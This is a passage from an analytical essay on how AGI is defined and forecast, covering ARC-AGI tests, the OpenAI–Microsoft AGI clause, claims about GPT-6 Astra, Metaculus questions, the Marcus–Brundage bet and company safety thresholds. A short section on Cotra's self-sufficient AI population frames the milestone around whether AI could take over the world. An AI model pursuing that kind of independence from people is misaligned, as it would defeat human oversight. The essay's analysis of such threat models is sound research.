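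A version that could be settled might work as follows, with invented numbers. Designers who don't work for ARC Prize or an AI company get six months to produce 100 new tasks. A task counts only if at least eight in ten untrained adults solve it within 20 minutes. The AI gets the same information and the same time, with a harness both sides agreed on beforehand. An AI that would fail 3 percent of such tasks has about a 5 percent chance of solving all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result would therefore show that tasks most people can solve but the AI can't had become rare, and Chollet could say in advance whether he would accept rare as close enough to impossible.

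Even without such a procedure, how long each version lasted is informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one, based on The Decoder's description of both as effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months, at least with the adapter. If machines keep taking less time to master each new set of tasks that people find easy, the criterion is closer to being met, even if nobody can say exactly when it will be.

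Faisal reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will test invention with tasks that require new ideas. The test will fit the foundation's 2024 criterion if ordinary people can do these tasks easily. If only exceptional people can, an AI could fail the test and still match human intelligence, and the foundation would have moved the goalposts.

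## How companies and governments have changed what AGI means

ARC Prize publishes the rules of its tests, so anyone can see when it changes them. For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which billions of dollars depended on whether AGI had arrived, but they never published its definition of AGI.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Microsoft got commercial rights to OpenAI's technology but would lose them if OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu's essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) describes this clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission. Investors could profit from earlier systems, but AGI would be too important for one company to own.

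The table is based mainly on *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), in which the software developer Simon Willison used OpenAI's announcements and press reports to trace how the rule changed.

| Date | Rule | Who could settle it | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | AGI means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Nobody named | No stated measure |
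| July 2019 | Microsoft may sell "pre-AGI" technology | OpenAI's board | By declaring AGI |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits | Accountants, up to a point | Profit forecasts |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and experts verify it | OpenAI, then a panel | Unpublished criteria |
| February 2026 | Definition and process "unchanged" | As before | As before |
| April 2026 | Payments run through 2030 whether or not AGI arrives | Anyone | A calendar |

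OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could be measured by tasks, jobs or pay. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the value of work depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

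AI can also change the value of the work it does. Suppose workers earn $100, including $60 for tasks that AI does better, so AI meets the definition. Employers then hand those tasks to AI, and competition pushes their price down to $10, while people still earn $40 for the rest. The tasks AI does better now account for only $10 of the $50 total, so it no longer meets the definition, although it hasn't become less capable. Weighting each task by what it paid in 2018 would solve this problem, but the Charter doesn't mention any such method.

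The 2019 arrangement with Microsoft let OpenAI decide whether AGI had been reached, even though OpenAI had a stake in the answer. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring AGI, and the contract didn't define the term.

The $100 billion figure became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. This made sense in a contract because the investors could collect their money before Microsoft lost its rights. But a company can make enormous profits from a narrow product, as Marcus pointed out about the iPhone, and an AGI might earn little if competitors sold similar systems cheaply. The rule therefore had much less to do with intelligence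 than the Charter's definition did. It was easier to check, though someone would still have had to estimate what the systems could earn.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI, so a declaration of AGI would matter less than before.

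The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had announced neither the panel's criteria nor its members. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature declaration but couldn't intervene if OpenAI built an AGI without declaring it.

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" then. A prediction with a deadline is still untestable if the people who made it can define its terms when the deadline arrives.

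In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining its arrival had not changed. Both were secret, so outsiders still did not know what the rule was. Then, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Anyone could apply the new payment rule, but only because it no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

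### Astra and the "AGI era"

Four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

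Reporters disagreed about whether the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI came from OpenAI or only from its president. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI considered Astra to be probably the start of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI, though its president personally thought "we're there".

Under the October 2025 rules, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to make a formal declaration, which a panel would have checked. By September 2026, Brockman could speak without triggering either step. Ending the clause removed a check on such statements but also a reason to make them, because a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI money.

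Brockman's colleagues gave different answers. Huxiu reports that about a week before the launch, Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80 percent of the way. Altman's forecast has a deadline, but he would judge whether it had been met, and outsiders can't examine an internal system. Chen's figure can't be checked because he gave no unit for measuring the distance.

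On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already declared AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. But a system that is only good at certain tasks isn't general, so this claim removes generality from the meaning of AGI. It is also unclear what the September declaration added to the one in March.

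Nobody has shown that Astra meets the Charter's definition. That would require comparing it with human workers across most of the economy, and the Charter makes no exception for physical work such as nursing or roofing, which a software model can't do. Astra also may not be "highly autonomous". According to Huxiu, it can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, at which tasks, and with which tools.

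Some sceptics were no more precise. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He didn't name one, and no number of successes by Astra would prove him wrong. Johnson said she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a reason to say the question can't be answered yet, rather than to answer no.

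### Comparing Astra with older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI", and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

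The proposals it collected differ widely. In the Lovelace test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. The Wozniak coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of ordinary human jobs a machine can do, which makes it the closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. The society also included ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed.

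For some of these tests, the only evidence was about earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on others. The society listed the results that OpenAI reported, including 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on a test of computer use and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Scores this uneven could be used to support either an enthusiast's view or a sceptic's.

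The society also warned against crediting one system with the abilities of several. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but an internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. Even if a company's models can together do everything a person can, the company may not have a single model that can.

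This comparison couldn't settle whether Astra was AGI, because nobody had agreed which tests a system must pass, or how many, but it did show what evidence was missing. Brockman or Huang could have chosen any test on the list before speaking.

### Levels, profiles and other names

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a set of levels. It separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult. The higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, at the 99th, and better than everyone. The paper placed the chatbots of the time at the Emerging level of general AI.

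Under this scheme, AGI had arrived by 2023 at the lowest level but not at the next one up, so anyone using the scheme to claim that AGI has arrived has to say which level they mean. But the paper didn't supply a set of tasks for measuring the levels, so two people could still place the same model at different levels.

According to Huxiu, DeepMind introduced a new framework in March 2026 that divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and compares AI with ordinary people on each. The company offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties that it thought most lacked good ones. It found that leading models were better than most people at mathematics and recalling facts, but worse at learning from new experience and reading social situations. Each of these findings can be falsified separately, even though the overall profile doesn't establish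 whether a model is AGI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI because he thinks it sounds too much like science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. "Smarter" is as hard to measure here as in OpenAI's second definition. But Amodei has also given a date, late 2026 or early 2027, so people can soon compare the description with what exists.

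A Huxiu essay points out that the people who set these standards also build the systems. It doesn't treat this as a conspiracy, since the builders know the technology best.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites and reports. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for something that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. But the order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), applies the name to everything that federal law already calls AI. That covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals people have set, which would include an email spam filter.

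Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the only consultation mentioned in the order was a poll on Trump's social network, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress.

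The new name makes existing statements ambiguous, though it doesn't change which systems the law covers. Six days before the order, two members of Congress had proposed banning superintelligence, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such a ban would cover spam filters if read with the order's definition. The law firm Wiley warns in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international standards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to use "SI" only for models that reach or come close to real superintelligence.

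Forecasters face the same problem. If someone had predicted in 2025 that the US government would announce the use of superintelligence before 2030, the prediction would have literally come true as soon as an agency updated its website, even though no machine had become more capable.

### Upward and downward drift

The meaning of AGI has moved in both directions. Researchers who adopted the term in the early 2000s expected human-level AI to come first and superintelligence later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason much better than people do. If Bach means this as a requirement for general intelligence, humans don't meet it.

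Ben Goertzel, another of those pioneers, says Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. That would be a fair objection to calling Astra superintelligent, but it is roughly what one would expect if Astra were human-level. He also says Astra lacks a creative spark, which could count against either claim.

Several groups benefit when the definition of AGI becomes more demanding. Sceptics don't have to admit that what they doubted has happened. Companies that have reached one goal can raise money for a more distant one. Until April 2026, Microsoft also had a reason to want a demanding definition, because it would have lost revenue and research rights if AGI had been verified.

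Brockman's and Huang's statements weakened the meaning of AGI, bringing it closer to what current products can do. Both had a commercial incentive. OpenAI was launching a model, and Huang's post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it and the 400,000 to come. A government that wants credit for leading in AI also benefits from giving existing systems a more impressive name.

Agüera y Arcas offers a principled defence of a low bar for AGI. He argues that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, as they are in *Levels of AGI*. In his view, the first large language models were already AGI because they were general, even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He and Norvig made this argument in 2023, and he has kept to it. He works for a company that sells language models, but critics can dispute his claim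 on its substance by questioning whether a system trained on language really acquires an open-ended range of skills.

### Driving to the Bay Area

There is also an innocent explanation for the confusion. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares it to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area, whose borders nobody has defined. A driver leaving Chicago still knows which way to go and knows that the car hasn't arrived. Near the end of the trip, the passengers may start arguing about whether some outlying town counts. They can disagree without anyone having changed the destination or lied about it, because they didn't need a precise border until then.

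If Irving is right, people should argue most about AGI when they are close to it. This fits much of what happened in September 2026, when three executives at one company gave three different answers, as did three longtime researchers with no common employer. It also counters an argument in Huxiu that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because the dispute would have ended if it had. But the disagreement doesn't prove that AGI is close either, since exaggerated advertising would cause the same dispute.

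Irving's comparison only excuses disagreement about borderline cases, and a spam filter is nowhere near superintelligent. Vagueness also doesn't explain why a contract would define AGI by investors' profits.

One could distinguish vagueness from self-interest by checking whether people's verdicts on AGI follow their incentives. If vagueness is the only problem, people who profit from AGI's arrival should declare it about as often as equally informed people who don't. But simply comparing the two groups could mislead, because people who believe AGI is near are more likely to join AI companies. Checking whether the same people change their verdicts when their incentives change would be more informative.

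The end of the AGI clause was such a change, and it doesn't fit the simplest explanation based on self-interest. For years OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, but it didn't. Its president said AGI was here only after that reason had gone, though the company still had publicity to gain in September. OpenAI may have held back earlier because it feared a legal fight with Microsoft or a panel's refusal, or because its models before Astra were much worse.

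Another sign is whether the speaker will answer a more specific question instead. Passengers who honestly disagree about the Bay Area can agree on which town they are in and how far it is from San Francisco. Brockman could have named the kinds of work that Astra does better than people and the kinds it doesn't, without using the word "AGI". Someone who wants the prestige of the word has less reason to replace it with specifics.

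The easiest check is whether Brockman would apply the same standard to competitors. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness than Astra did at launch. One benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equal, but if a rival's model matches Astra at the work that persuaded Brockman, he should be willing to say that the rival has built AGI too.

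## Attempts to define AGI so that a question about it can resolve

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended his annual *State of AI Report* with nine predictions for the coming year, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that this was the only one of the nine that Benaich did not define. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and if one has several conditions, he checks them all. To grade this one, he will have to pick a definition of AGI after seeing which definitions would make him right.

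Resolution criteria written in advance prevent the goalposts from moving. For AGI, they have to cover the pass mark, the deadline and the judge, but they should also specify whether one system must do everything or several may share the work, and what help a system may have, such as training on similar tasks or special software. They should say whether someone must run the test or whether good reason to expect a pass is enough. Since these questions can stay open for years, the criteria also need a fallback in case a test is no longer available.

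### Two questions on Metaculus

The best-known attempt is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which about 1,800 people have forecast. It resolves when a single system can do four things:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
2. score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas
3. match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
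4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so that nobody can win by bundling separate programs together.

The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation, but never awarded it. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and later ended the contest. Metaculus has since struggled to resolve questions based on this standard. In late 2024, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which defines the criterion, was closed to new forecasts but still unresolved. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* resolved as "Ambiguous". GPT-4.5 persuaded interrogators that it was the human in 73 percent of five-minute games, but because the contest has ended, nobody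 can say for certain whether that would have satisfied its judges.

The SAT criterion has a less obvious problem because it limits how many SAT exams the training data can include. Language models learn from much of the public web, which presumably contains more than ten SAT exams, and companies rarely publish their training data. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail because of this limit, or pass without outsiders being able to confirm it.

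Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, considered the Atari game the only test not yet passed. Other forecasters have thought the Turing test harder, because it is the only one of the four in which people try to make the machine fail. Developers have little commercial reason to run these tests.

According to a copy of the rules credited to Our World in Data (2023), a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers can replace a demonstration, so a company could try to resolve the question with a press release. If people dispute the statement, the question's author, listed on Metaculus as Anthony, chooses two AI experts and the three of them vote. Brockman's "AGI era" remark didn't qualify because he named none of the four criteria.

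The stricter question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The prediction market Manifold reproduces its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour test in which judges question it using text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. It must also average 90 percent on a large question-and-answer test covering many subjects, with at least 75 percent in each, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

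These criteria don't depend on a contest still being held, and the site's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. But a system that could do any office job would leave the question open if it couldn't build the car. Many errors in an answer key could also leave it open, because a system that knew a subject perfectly might then score below 75 percent in it.

A question that requires every item on a list also can't resolve yes until the last item is met. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four criteria has an 80 percent chance of being met by some date. If the four are independent, the chance that all are met by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If they tend to be met together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed the chance of the least likely criterion.

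The early medians in the table below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Longterm Wiki preserved the March 2026 figure, and the others come directly from Metaculus.

| When people made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for the stricter question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
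| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open at the last of these dates. Between 2022 and 2023, as language models improved, forecasters brought the first median forward by almost 17 years and the second by about 26. But by June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI about two and a half years later than they had in 2023, even though AI had improved enormously. They had probably learned more about how long it takes for anyone to run, and agree on, the four tests than about AI. In the latest forecast, they still gave a 25% chance of a date after October 2029, which would be strange if the question were only about when a machine could chat, interpret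 pronouns, do school mathematics and play one old video game.

A system could also meet all four criteria without being general in any ordinary sense, since none of them requires holding a job or finishing a long project. The Decoder nevertheless presented the 2023 median in its headline as a prediction of "human-like AI".

### Ten tasks and a bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they chose ten tasks at three levels.

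| Level | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot and characters of a new film; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

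If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91 percent (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men have promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity, and the odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance.

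The terms avoid the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge* by letting the judges count a task as done even if nobody has attempted it. The judges, a panel that both men accept, will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems.

Requiring eight of ten also means that one or two badly chosen tasks needn't spoil the result. If each task independently had an 80 percent chance of success, AI would do at least eight with probability 68 percent, but all ten with probability only 11 percent. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage proposed a revised version in which a system must correctly convert all 20 papers from a set covering different fields. The papers would use only theorems and definitions that existing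 computer libraries contain or that can be traced back to them with a little extra reading.

In exchange, Marcus and Brundage gave up some precision, because the judges have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre or persuasive, and two reasonable panels could disagree. The bar is also very high, since hardly any human could do eight of the tasks. A system that matched ordinary adults on the first four and experts on the next two would score six and lose. Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI. That is defensible, but a score of six or seven would then be poor evidence that AGI hadn't arrived.

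No panel has ruled on any of the tasks. Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. In *2025 in AI predictions*, he had forecast that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. He is a party to the bet, so he isn't a neutral judge of either statement.

Some tasks now look within reach. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, but ARC Prize built those small games for testing, and the bet covers almost any new game. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is relevant to two other tasks. It was an extraordinary discovery, but the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and Levent Alpöge guided the early work. Claude's 17 million lines of checkable proof suggest that the conversion task may be the closest to being met, although converting other people's published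 proofs is different work. For the tasks on films, novels and legal briefs, the dispute is mostly about reliability, since chatbots plainly succeed some of the time. Marcus's count of zero therefore depends on how often a system may fail, which the bet leaves to the judges.

Narrower questions are easier to settle, though not always easy. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded a bet in 2026 over whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she had decided the prediction was wrong, but then found the matter "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed".

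### A score based on tests of people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this using ten broad abilities derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

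| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

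The models scored zero for storage because they cannot keep learning from experience, for example by remembering a story from one session to the next. The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two totals, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. Anyone may test a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Allowing newer tests keeps the definition from becoming outdated as a fixed benchmark would, but two testers could give the same model different scores, and there is no judge to decide which score counts.

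Critics have focused on how the ten scores are averaged. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories. It would still get nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes averaging, which lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

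The choice of weights matters if someone reads 57 percent as a measure of progress towards AGI, because different weights would give a different score. It doesn't affect whether a system is AGI, because a total of 100 requires full marks in everything, whatever the weights.

Requiring a score of 100 means an AI could fail only because it can't keep time with a rhythm or move a pointer accurately, since both abilities are tested. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing and would not qualify as a general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could fix this by accepting a slightly lower total, provided they chose it before a model came close. Marcus co-wrote the paper, so he has at least endorsed a more measurable standard than his own definition.

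### Removing the humans

After some commentators claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed in January 2026 that people argue about a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. If every human suddenly died, these AIs, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to repair their own hardware, mine quartz, manufacture chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

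Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because she is interested in whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. The milestone also exposes disagreements that the word "AGI" hides, since many people who say AGI is already here would find her dates for it absurd.

Later that year, in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided progress toward full automation into stages, each defined by what would happen to a sector's output if its people or its machines were removed.

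| Stage | Definition | Cotra's guess for AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Machines can make some progress without any humans | Within a couple of years, and possibly already |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans | About two years later |
| Supremacy | Removing the humans would speed progress up | Within another year |

Farming hasn't reached even the first stage. Tractors multiply what farmers produce, but without people there would be no harvest. Chess has reached the last stage, because a human partner can only make a strong program play worse. Cotra sets six milestones by applying the three stages to both AI research and AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power stations.

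These milestones are much clearer than "AGI", but they're hard to observe because nobody will remove all the humans to test them. Cotra expects the world to pass research adequacy without noticing, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely manage it. She also expects a period when a few people still work in AI production and nobody knows whether they are replaceable. A forecasting question would need a substitute that people could check, such as an experiment in which a company leaves one research project entirely to AI for three months. Success would be informative, though the AIs would still depend on people for everything outside the project.

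### What a change of wording does

Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take. She had earlier defined AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25 percent. She calls the 25 percent "pretty arbitrary". Choosing 5 percent or 50 percent instead would change the forecast date.

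Differences between groups of forecasters are harder to interpret. Lee contrasts Benaich's "AGI 2027" with a spring 2026 survey by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050, about 20 years later than the median on Metaculus's stricter question. LEAP also asked different people, so the difference in wording may explain only part of the gap.

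The survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite is better evidence, because it produced both the median of 2047 for every *task* and the median of 2116 for every *occupation*. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents thought of nurses and plumbers when asked about occupations, and of things they had already seen computers do when asked about tasks. Whatever the reason, neither median can be the researchers' considered view of when AI will match people at everything.

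### Whether to drop the word

Some critics think people should stop using the term. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors argued in 2025 that researchers should not treat AGI as the field's guiding goal and should name specific goals instead. They think the word creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about which goals are worth pursuing. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, calls AGI a myth that distracts policymakers from real problems. Cotra, who takes the danger of AI much more seriously than Mueller does, also tries to avoid the term because she thinks it "practically begs to be watered down". Marcus disagrees and thinks its meaning is reasonably clear.

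A vague word can still support precise questions. Economists argue about what a recession is, but anyone can forecast whether a country's output will fall for two quarters in a row. Forecasters can also ask whether people will call a system AGI. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and the question resolved as "No" without anyone defining AGI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that the purpose of a definition is to pick out something important. People may call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI, but they then need another name for an AI that employers would prefer to a human for almost any job.

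This reply works only if people read the answer together with its criteria. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, and in the second half of 2026 the median was 28.1. If an unplayed Atari game or a defunct chatbot contest delays the first date, the gap gets shorter without AI having improved any faster. Readers will still naturally take the median as an estimate of how fast AI will improve after matching people.

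## Danger thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Several AI companies have published indicators that are meant to change what they do, unlike a Metaculus question about AGI, which doesn't require anyone to act when it resolves. In a safety policy, a company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and states which safeguards it will add once a model has that ability. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

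### From wording to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that, with only the best AI of 2023, would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

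Anthropic also promises in the policy that a CB-1 model will have at least ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges and security against theft of the model. For a CB-2 model, it promises protections at least that strong over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats.

Anthropic writes in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It runs automated tests and exercises with human experts, and then its staff decide whether the model has passed. A company employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

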